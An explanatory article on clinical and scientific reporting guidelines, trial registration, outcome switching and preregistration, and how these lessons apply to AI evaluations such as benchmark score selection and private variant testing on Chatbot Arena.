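# Clinical and scientific reporting guidelines adapted for AI evaluation

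## What reporting guidelines are, where they came from and which study each covers

A reporting guideline lists the minimum information that a report of a given kind of study must contain. Medical researchers have written hundreds of them since the mid-1990s, for drug trials, diagnostic tests, animal experiments and many other kinds of study, and since 2020 they have written a growing number for studies of artificial intelligence (AI). A guideline is usually a checklist of a few dozen items, often with a flow diagram and a longer paper that explains each item and gives examples. Authors use the checklist when they write up a study, and editors, peer reviewers and readers use it to find missing information. *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) adds that developers must follow an explicit method and reach some form of consensus,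 which separates a guideline from one expert's advice.

Suppose a company reports that its AI model "matches doctors" at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. Before believing this, a reader would want to know at least the following:

- Which doctors took part, how experienced they were, and whether they had the patient's history and as much time as they would have in a clinic.
- Where the X-rays came from and which ones the researchers threw out. A model can look excellent once somebody has removed the blurred images.
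- How the researchers settled the right answer for each X-ray. This *reference standard*, the best available method of finding the truth, might be a CT scan, a panel of specialists or one radiologist's old notes.
- Whether any of the test images also sat in the model's training data.
- Which version of the model produced the result, and with what settings.
- Who would use the model, on which patients and for which decision (its *intended use*), and whether the study tested it alone or alongside a doctor.
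- Whether the researchers chose their measure of success before or after they saw the results.
- What mistakes each side made, since missing a severe case and raising a false alarm may count the same in an accuracy score.

The word "matches" can also mislead. If the doctors read 85 of 100 X-rays correctly and the model read 84 of a different 100 correctly, the gap is one point. But with samples this small, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 11 points in the doctors' favour to about 9 in the model's, so the company could print the same headline even if its model were clearly worse.

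Published reports leave out much of this information. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review of medical trials of systems that generate text and other content, covered 74 reports. Only 20 gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, and two did not name the model family. Readers can't repeat a trial without these details, but some of the omissions may not be the researchers' fault. Half of the reports concerned off-the-shelf commercial products, whose makers may not have shown the researchers the prompt.

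### Reporting, conduct and appraisal

People often use the word "guideline" for three different things. A reporting guideline lists what authors must disclose. A standard for conduct sets out how to run a study. In medicine, the best known is Good Clinical Practice, the international standard for trials on people. An appraisal tool helps readers judge a finished study, chiefly its *risk of bias*, the likelihood that flaws in design, conduct or analysis pushed the result away from the truth. PROBAST+AI is an appraisal tool for studies of prediction models.

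A fully reported study can still be a bad one. If the company with the pneumonia model wrote that two first-year trainees had read each X-ray on a phone for ten seconds, it would have described its comparison group well, but the comparison would be nearly worthless. Full reporting lets readers see that. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, describes them in *What are reporting guidelines?* as neither design standards nor tools for appraising quality. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, likewise warn against using their checklist for randomised trials to assess a trial's quality.

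In practice, researchers do not always keep to this distinction, sometimes for good reason. Reading the checklist while planning a study helps a researcher notice decisions she would otherwise have made by default, and both EQUATOR and Hopewell and colleagues encourage that use. In other cases, researchers simply confuse the two. In *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026) count PROBAST+AI as a reporting guideline. They also grade the guidelines with AGREE II, which is designed to judge clinical practice guidelines that advise doctors on treatment. As a result, they fault TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models, for not clearly presenting the options for managing a patient's condition, which is not the purpose of a reporting checklist.

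There are more tools for reporting AI studies than for assessing them. Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, searched the literature up to April 2024 and found 46 tools: 26 for reporting, 16 for critical appraisal, two for study quality and two for risk of bias.

### From CONSORT to the EQUATOR Network

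The model for most of these lists is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, which medical editors, statisticians and trial researchers published in 1996. It covers randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign participants by chance to an intervention or a comparison. Doctors rely on these trials more than on any other kind of study, but reports of them often left out information that readers needed to check them. Hopewell and colleagues open their paper with the statistician Douglas Altman's complaint that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

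The failure of trial reports to describe *allocation concealment* did much to start the work that led to CONSORT. Allocation concealment means keeping whoever enrols patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who can see that the next place is in the placebo group may hold a very sick patient back for the place after it, and then the groups differ before treatment begins. Readers can't rule this out if a report contains only the word "randomised". Participants at a 1993 meeting that eventually led to CONSORT had new evidence on allocation concealment. Two separate groups, SORT (Standardised Reporting of Trials) and the Asilomar group, put forward proposals in 1994, and CONSORT grew out of both.

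The CONSORT group revised its guideline in 2001, 2010 and 2025, and the checklist grew from 22 items to 25 and then 30. Some additions were made to address a particular abuse. For example, the 2010 version added an item on changes to a trial's outcomes after it began, because researchers had found that published papers frequently left out outcomes planned in the protocol, the written plan of the study.

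For the 2025 version of CONSORT, Hopewell and colleagues added seven items, rewrote three and removed one. They also grouped several items into a new section on open science, which covers where and when the trial was registered, where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan, whether and how data and code are shared, and who funded the trial. Trial protocols have their own checklist, SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials), which dates from 2013. The CONSORT and SPIRIT groups merged after a meeting in Oxford in January 2020 and updated both checklists together, so the two now share much of their wording. Many journals endorse CONSORT, and the trials they publish tend to be reported more completely, although nobody has shown that endorsement is the cause.

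Other kinds of study were also poorly reported. Moher and colleagues cite a check of 80 trials and reviews that a journal for family doctors and general physicians selected to summarise in 2005 and 2006; 41 of them described the treatment inadequately. By then other groups had begun writing reporting checklists for other study designs, and someone needed to keep track of them. According to *Strategies to improve the quality of reporting nursing research*, EQUATOR (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research) began as a British-funded project in 2006, with 27 people from 10 countries, and became a network in 2008.

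As its *what we do and how we are organised* sets out, the EQUATOR Network keeps a free online library of reporting guidelines, runs courses for authors, advises journals and helps groups that want to write a new guideline. Those groups write the guidelines. The library has grown quickly. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* (2022) reported 468 guidelines, and the EQUATOR Network's home page advertised more than 700 in June 2026. Their quality has varied. Moher and colleagues (2010) cited a review of 81 guidelines that found their development was often inadequate.

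### How experts make a guideline: CONSORT-AI

Their remedy was an 18-step procedure, from establishing that a field needs a guideline to updating it years later. The central step is a meeting of no more than about 30 people, which Moher and colleagues estimated would cost roughly 75,000 Canadian dollars, plus at least 10,000 for preparation and 35,000 for a small group to write the text afterwards. They recommend running a *Delphi survey* before the meeting, in which experts vote anonymously over several rounds and the organisers feed the answers from each round into the next. The survey includes people who cannot travel, and anonymity keeps a well-known professor's vote from counting for more than anyone else's.

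CONSORT-AI was developed by this procedure. It is an *extension*, a set of items added to an existing guideline for a special case, in this case trials of AI tools. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) describe its development in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. They began in May 2019 by searching ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of trials, and found 316 registered trials of AI. Of these, 62 had finished and seven had published results. Only two of the seven reports referred to CONSORT.

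A team of four searched the seven studies and an earlier review of AI in medical imaging for AI-specific issues that the general checklist did not cover. After consulting a steering group and 19 other experts, they had 29 candidate items. The team asked for a second set of votes on 26 of these because they were also preparing SPIRIT-AI, the matching extension for protocols.

In September 2019 the organisers invited 169 people to the Delphi survey, including clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, journal editors, regulators, company representatives and patients. Participants scored each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that the item was important and critical. The first round received 103 responses and the second 91. Participants also proposed 12 new items, which brought the total to 41.

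In January 2020, 31 of the participants met for two days in Birmingham. For each item, they reviewed the median score and the spread from the survey, discussed the item, adjusted its wording and then voted on electronic keypads, again anonymously. The steering group had decided beforehand that an item needed 80% of the votes. One item, on how a trial dealt with poor or missing input data, got 77%, which was one vote short if all 31 people voted. After a long discussion, the group reworded it and agreed unanimously to vote again, and it got 97%. An item's wording can therefore decide whether it meets a fixed threshold.

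After some items were merged or split, 14 remained, of which 11 were new and three elaborated on existing CONSORT items. Another 34 people tried out the checklist, which led only to wording changes, and the final version appeared in September 2020.

The 14 items reflect what a broad and well-informed group considered essential at the start of 2020. The group's agreement does not show whether reports containing those items serve readers better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the group had limited evidence. Few completed trials existed, and the search used current terms such as "machine learning", so it missed work on older "expert systems" and "clinical decision support systems", which carry similar risks. The group met almost three years before ChatGPT was released. Most medical AI at the time detected, diagnosed or sorted cases, and this probably shaped the choice of items. The group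 also left out systems that go on learning after release because it lacked real examples in health care.

CONSORT 2025 used a larger survey, with 317 participants in the first round and 290 in the third, and 30 experts then met online. But the polls at that meeting were advisory, with no threshold, and the executive group settled the wording afterwards. Moher and colleagues hold that there is no single correct way to do this. A fixed threshold at least lets outsiders see why an item was included or left out.

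### Matching the study to the guideline

Which list applies depends on the question the study set out to answer. The table uses the pneumonia model as its running example.

| Kind of study | Example | General guideline | Guideline for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol of a randomised trial | The plan for the trial in the next row | SPIRIT 2025 | SPIRIT-AI (2020) |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides whose X-rays the model reads as well as the doctor; researchers compare recovery | CONSORT 2025 | CONSORT-AI (2020) |
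| Diagnostic accuracy | Researchers compare the model's readings with CT scans | STARD | STARD-AI (2025) |
| Prediction model | The model estimates each patient's risk of death within 30 days | TRIPOD+AI (2024) | TRIPOD+AI (2024) |
| Early live use | A few doctors use the model on real patients for the first time | – | DECIDE-AI (2022) |
| Language model | A chatbot advises patients with a cough, or a model summarises their notes | – | CHART (2025) for health advice; TRIPOD-LLM (2025) for most other medical uses |
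| Systematic review | A team collects and weighs every study of such models | PRISMA 2020 | PRISMA-AI, still expected when Cabello and colleagues wrote |

Two rows can apply to one study. STARD covers studies of how often a test correctly identifies people with and without a condition. A prediction model may estimate the probability that a condition is present, so a study of a model that reads X-rays can plausibly fall under either the diagnostic row or the prediction model row. The diagnostic row is among the newest, since STARD-AI was published in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025).

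*Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, by Huo, Collins and colleagues, sorts the guidelines for language models by the aim of the research. The CHART statement, *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025), covers studies of how well a chatbot summarises clinical evidence and gives health advice. TRIPOD-LLM is much broader, covering work that ranges from building a model to using one to draft medical documents or predict outcomes. GAMER applies when researchers used a generative AI tool to help write the paper itself. Huo and colleagues add that anyone who runs a randomised trial of a chatbot should still follow CONSORT.

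An extension has to be used with its parent guideline, but at present the two do not match. CONSORT-AI follows the numbering of the 2010 CONSORT checklist, so its six items on describing the AI tool come under item 5, which is now item 13. Hopewell and colleagues declare the 2010 checklist obsolete and promise to realign the extensions with the new one. Until then, they advise authors to use the extensions as they stand. Anyone reporting an AI trial therefore has to match the two checklists by hand.

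Many more guidelines exist than the table shows. Kolbinger, Veldhuizen and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence*, found 26 for medical AI, 12 of them for a single specialty or field such as dermatology, psychiatry or dental research. They classed the process for reaching agreement as comprehensive in nine of the 26, collaborative in six and expert-led in eleven. Vinay and colleagues listed 27 published between 2020 and 2025, including appraisal tools. Some guidelines cover nearly the same ground. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines’ Adherence in Nephrology* notes the overlap between MINIMAR and MI-CLAIM, two 2020 lists of minimum information about clinical AI models. An accuracy study in radiology could reasonably use either STARD-AI or CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging.

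*What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (2026), which synthesizes research on authors' experiences, reports complaints that extensions have become excessive and that several may apply to one study. If an item is missing, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the authors hid something or followed a different checklist.

Although there are many reporting guidelines, they leave a gap for one of the most common kinds of AI study, the *benchmark* test, in which a general-purpose model is run on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and its score is published. EQUATOR's library is for health research, and *Reporting guidelines for oncology research* describes its scope as primarily studies of humans and pre-clinical work on animals. CHART and TRIPOD-LLM cover language models only in medicine. A test of the same model on mathematics,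 programming or law appears to fall outside every guideline in the table. Researchers in other fields have proposed checklists for such tests, but none has the standing that CONSORT has with medical journals. A developer can publish a benchmark score without reporting the prompts, the number of attempts or the exact version of the model, and no editor will ask for a completed checklist.

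## Fixing the outcomes before the results are known

Researchers who measure 20 things and report only the one that came out well can still complete every checklist item for that measurement, and readers will never learn about the other 19.

A company that tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes has a 64% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. Each outcome therefore has a 95% chance of correctly coming out as non-significant, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or 36%. If the test looks for differences in either direction, half of the false positives favour the placebo, and the chance of at least one that favours the drug is about 40%. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated,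 since patients who breathe more easily usually sleep better too, and this lowers both the 64% and the 40%. Even so, a company that can choose its outcome after seeing the results has a good chance of finding a benefit to report.

### Protocol, registration and report

Medical researchers deal with this problem by publicly committing to their outcomes in advance. They write a protocol that names a *primary outcome*, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked, and usually several secondary ones. Before they enrol the first patient, they register the trial by entering its design and outcomes in a public database that dates every entry. When the trial ends, they report the results for the registered outcomes.

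In a trial of the pneumonia model, the primary outcome might be death from any cause within 30 days of the X-ray, with length of hospital stay as a secondary outcome. If the model left deaths unchanged but shortened stays, the report would have to lead with the result for deaths. The wording has to be exact, because a researcher who registered "recovery" could later choose between discharge from hospital, a clear X-ray and a normal temperature, at one week or at four.

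Researchers may still add, drop or replace an outcome after a trial has begun, often for good reasons. CONSORT permits this if they report and explain the change. *Outcome switching* means changing an outcome without telling the reader.

A 1997 law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and the rule took effect in 2005. Registrations rose by 73% within five months, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). In 2007 Congress required sponsors of many trials to register them and post the results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its detailed rule in 2016. Sponsors generally have one year from a trial's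 primary completion date to post results. This duty also covers negative results and products that never reach the market, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

The duty covers only products that the FDA regulates, and it excludes phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). A trial of a general-purpose chatbot would often fall outside the duty, although a journal could still refuse to publish an unregistered trial.

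Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues cite more than $5 billion in accrued fines that the government had not collected, and note that many journals that nominally follow the editors' rule still publish trials registered late or never. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that, by the agency's internal count, 29.6% of the trials required to post results had posted none. Formal notices of noncompliance, which can lead to fines, have been much rarer. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex received them in October.

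### Selective publication

The best-known evidence of what happens without these rules comes from antidepressant trials. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, and the FDA receives the protocols before those trials begin, so its reviews include the trials that failed. For a study published in 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals.

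The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those. Only 4 of the other 37 had been published in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgment. The rest were either unpublished or presented as positive. As a result, the drugs' average effect was about a third larger in the journals (0.41) than in the FDA's files (0.31). These are standardised effects, meaning the gap between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores.

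*Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, but 23 of those 32 appeared in articles that combined several trials. Only 12% of such pooled articles examined the original question of whether the drug beat placebo.

Turner and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials accurately. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published. The other two appeared in a single article that pooled them and used a method other than the planned one to handle dropouts, which turned two non-significant results into a significant one. Publication inflated the average effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and by roughly zero when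 the team counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

The team thinks that registration and the 2007 law played a major part in the improvement, but adds that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway. Its list of the 30 newer trials gives some support to registration, because all six unpublished trials are among the eight with no registry number, and every registered trial was published in some form. The unregistered trials may simply have been older, though. Registration seems to have made trials harder to hide, but it did not guarantee honest reporting, since the two trials in the misleading article had registry numbers.

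A second study suggests a larger effect. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

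Kaplan and Irvin checked other explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo comparison in both periods. Large trials like these are nearly always published, so unpublished trials can't explain the drop. They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been able to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in about half of those trials, close to the earlier rate.

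The paper states that its design cannot show cause. All the trials in one group are older than those in the other, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Usual care for heart patients improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a more direct part in running trials. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials also began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their researchers could only have registered them after the trials were under way. They registered before publication, which limited what they could change when writing up the results, but this is a weaker safeguard than fixing the outcomes at the start. The fall from 57% to 8% therefore probably overstates what registration achieved.

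### Outcome switching and the COMPare project

Registration helps readers only if somebody compares the registered outcomes with the published ones. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT. For each trial, the team used a protocol dated before the trial began, or the registry entry if there was no such protocol. One researcher compared the outcomes with those in the article, a second checked the comparison, and a senior colleague repeated it. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours. If the trial's authors had declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported.

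The articles reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes as planned. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without declaring them as new. The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials (87%) with at least one discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
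| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The percentages for *BMJ* and *Annals* are based on four and nine outcomes, so they are weak evidence about those journals. The columns on letters are more informative. The journal with the best record on primary outcomes printed no letters, *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish one, and *BMJ* published its two only as online comments.

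The editors gave various reasons. The *New England Journal* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* cited lack of space, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of extra outcomes. *JAMA* also regarded mismatches with a registry as mainly the responsibility of the people who run it. Editors at *Annals* objected that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but CONSORT already allows authors to change outcomes if they declare the change.

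Twenty teams of trial authors replied to the 23 published letters. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) sorted their defences in a second *COMPare* paper. Some authors said that trials are hard work, that they had not meant to manipulate anything, or that the main finding would have been the same. One team said it had promised in its article to publish the missing outcomes later, but Goldacre and colleagues found no such promise there.

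Another defence deserves more sympathy. The team behind PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, replied that it had fixed its analysis plan before unblinding the data (learning which patients had taken which drug). Researchers who do this cannot choose the outcome that favours their drug, which removes most of the danger shown by the 64% calculation. But readers still need to be able to confirm the order of events, and Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes for this trial in two registries and a protocol from the same period.

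A single undeclared secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count towards the 87%. The team also treated each time point as a separate outcome, which one group of authors thought unfair. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether any discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion, but they cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined that question. Switching outcomes had favoured significant results in half of the trials.

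### Choosing the best score in an AI evaluation

A trial team may have a dozen outcomes to choose from. Someone who evaluates a language model can produce far more results in an afternoon, and can choose among them at several points:

- **Benchmark.** A developer runs a model on eight benchmarks and publishes the five on which it leads.
- **Metric.** The evaluator counts an answer as correct if it matches exactly, or if a second model accepts it, whichever gives the better number.
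- **Prompt.** The evaluator tries several wordings of the instructions and keeps the one with the highest score.
- **Number of attempts.** A model that solves a task once in ten tries can get full marks or one-tenth.
- **Variant.** The developer tests several versions of the model and publishes the score of the best.

Five prompts, three metrics and four variants give 60 possible scores for one benchmark. Making these choices is mostly ordinary development work, because the developer has to settle on a prompt and a version to release. It becomes a problem when the developer uses the same questions to choose the best combination and to report its score.

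If ten variants of a model would each answer 70% of all questions of a given kind correctly, and each is scored on 500 such questions, the standard error of each score (the typical size of its random error) is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or about 2.05 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or 3.2 points, above the true 70%. The top-scoring variant will therefore score about 73%, although it is no better than the others and would score about 70% on 500 new questions.

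This is enough to change a ranking. A rival model with a true accuracy of 71%, tested once on 500 questions, will score higher than the best of the ten weaker variants less than one time in five.

In practice, all ten variants usually answer the same 500 questions, which makes the bias smaller. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, all the scores rise together, so only the luck that differs between variants affects which one scores best. If the correlation between the variants' errors is r, the expected gain from picking the best score is multiplied by √(1 − r). With two independent variants of 70% accuracy, exactly one would be right on 42% of questions. If that happens on only 21% of questions, r is 0.5 and the expected best score is 72.2%. Near-identical variants give almost no gain. However, the whole group may still score two points too high or too low because of the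 questions in the sample.

Publishing all ten scores would let readers make this correction themselves, and testing the winner on fresh questions would make it unnecessary.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers have been able to select variants in this way on Chatbot Arena, one of the most influential public rankings. Anyone can type a prompt there, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of head-to-head comparisons.

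In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on two million of these contests. They found that developers could test several unreleased versions at once and publish only one of the scores. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models.

To measure the benefit, the team entered two identical copies of one of its own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The team also ran simulations but reported the results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

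Most of the authors work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the project after their own entry seemed to get fewer contests than its rivals.

LMArena, which has an interest in the leaderboard's reputation, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the real gain is around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that helping developers find their best model is good. It also said the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlap.

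LMArena is right that the 17-point gap is noise, but the best-of-many strategy exploits noise. Each copy's score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so its standard error was about 10. With that error, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average, which is of the same order as LMArena's figure and far below 100. The inflation is also temporary, because new votes arrive after release. If the old votes stay in the pool, an equal number of new ones halves it. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the developer's scores as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

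The dispute over size does not address another objection. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that when developers can quietly withdraw their weaker entries, everyone else loses information about how well those developers are doing. Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Publishing every score would do for the leaderboard what registration did for clinical trials, since nobody could hide an unfavourable test.

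### Registering AI evaluations

Medical registries accept trials of AI tools, but tests of models on benchmarks have no equivalent. The idea is not new. van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed questions that researchers on language technology could answer before a study, at a time when their field rarely discussed the practice. (Social scientists call registration *preregistration*, and the AI literature has mostly taken over their word.)

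By 2026 a few evaluators were fixing their outcomes in advance. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before any run that counted, the researchers put their predictions, the exact prompts, the pass/fail criteria for each stage and the scoring scripts in one file, together with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An automatic check recomputes the hash whenever somebody updates the project. If the researchers find a flaw later, they keep the original file as the reference for the experiments already run under it. This is close to the CONSORT rule on declared changes. The file fixes the decision threshold as well as the outcome.

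Preregistration is still easier to fake for a benchmark than for a five-year hospital trial, because an evaluator can run the benchmark in secret and register the plan the next day. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this by registering a test of models that don't exist yet. The study first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered the full protocol, with rules for which future models would qualify, and then applied it to six that came out afterwards. The first, Grok 4.20, served as the confirmatory test, and the other five showed whether the result held up across later releases. This works for outside researchers, but it would do much less to restrain a developer, who has the new model months before anyone else and can test it privately.

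*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers fix the model version, settings and prompts before they collect data. If they access a model through a company's servers, they also record the date of access, since the company may change the model without changing its name. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, has an item on whether an evaluation's developers published a dated plan before building it, including how they would choose and exclude tasks.

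All of these examples come from research papers, and none of the proposals is backed by anything comparable to the journal editors' rule.

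## Lessons from social science after the replication crisis

A researcher who has registered an outcome still has to decide how to analyse it. Suppose the team testing the pneumonia model registers death within 30 days as its primary outcome. It must decide whether to adjust for patients' age, what to assume about patients it lost track of, whether to include a hospital that installed the software late, whether to count a second visit as a new case, and whether to drop X-rays that the model could not read. If each of these five questions has two reasonable answers, there are 32 analyses, and some may show a benefit where others show none. Having many defensible ways to analyse the same data for the same question is called *analytic flexibility*. Psychologists also call these choices "researcher degrees of freedom".

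Psychologists learned how much this matters during the *replication crisis*, when many published findings did not hold up in repeat studies. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal that appeared to support the existence of psychic powers. Other researchers later repeated 100 psychology studies, and the number with significant results fell from 97 to 36 while the average effect halved (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021, *Comparing dream to reality*).

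### New data and new analyses

Three studies published in *Nature* in 2026 measured the problem across the social sciences. All three drew on papers from 2009 to 2018 that had been sampled for SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, collected new evidence on 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The new evidence gave a significant result in the same direction for 49% of the papers, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones. Small samples in the new studies can't explain most of the failures, because the typical one had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Some decline in effect size was inevitable, because the team repeated only positive results, and some of those were overestimates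 due to chance. The replication rate depends on the definition of success, and ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions the team applied.

Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested how much results depend on who analyses the data. They took one claim from each of 100 papers and gave the original data to at least five researchers, who each chose the analysis they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive result, and 2% found the opposite. The estimates matched much less often than the conclusions. Only 34% fell within 0.05 standardised units of the original, and 57% within 0.20.

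All the reanalysts agreed with the original study on 34% of the claims. If each reanalysis had been equally likely (74%) to agree, all five would have agreed on only about 22% of claims (0.74^5), so some claims depend on the choice of analysis much more than others. Experiments held up better under reanalysis than observational studies. Studies with large samples did no better than small ones, and analysts who rated themselves as experts departed from the original about as often as the rest.

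These figures could be too high or too low. The reanalysts had seen the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the same method, but scientists have an incentive to find something new. The team also excluded papers whose original results it had tried and failed to reproduce.

### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration, which the previous section covered for outcomes, can also commit researchers to an analysis. The plan then states how many people will take part, whom the study will exclude and which statistical model will test the hypothesis, so anyone can tell a planned test from one the researcher thought of after looking at the data.

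Preregistration only works if researchers follow the plan or declare their changes. Claesen and colleagues checked the first articles in *Psychological Science* to carry a preregistration badge. Of 38 plans, they set aside 11 that were too hard to identify or too vague to check. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan, one disclosed all its deviations, and 24 failed to fully disclose at least one deviation. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the exclusion rules. Many deviations were minor, and a strict audit can make honest work look bad. For example, one team disclosed that it had recruited 81 children instead of 80, and this still counted as a deviation. But the auditors also gave researchers the benefit of the doubt wherever a plan was ambiguous.

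Larger audits found the same pattern. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that 52% of the studies that could be assessed omitted a planned hypothesis.

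If preregistration stopped researchers from hunting for positive results, preregistered studies should report fewer of them. *Preregistration in practice*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies without preregistration and, contrary to the team's expectations, did not find a lower share of positive results. In economics, the detail of the plan seems to matter. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, by Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the pattern of results, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less sign of *p-hacking*, trying analyses until one comes out significant. Careful researchers may be more likely to write complete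 plans, so this comparison can't prove that the plans caused the improvement.

For a *Registered Report*, researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal before they collect data. Reviewers can still improve the design, and if they approve it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds. Once the data are in, the reviewers mainly check that the researchers followed the approved plan. This removes the motive to choose a flattering analysis to get published, because the journal can't reject the study for a null or dull result.

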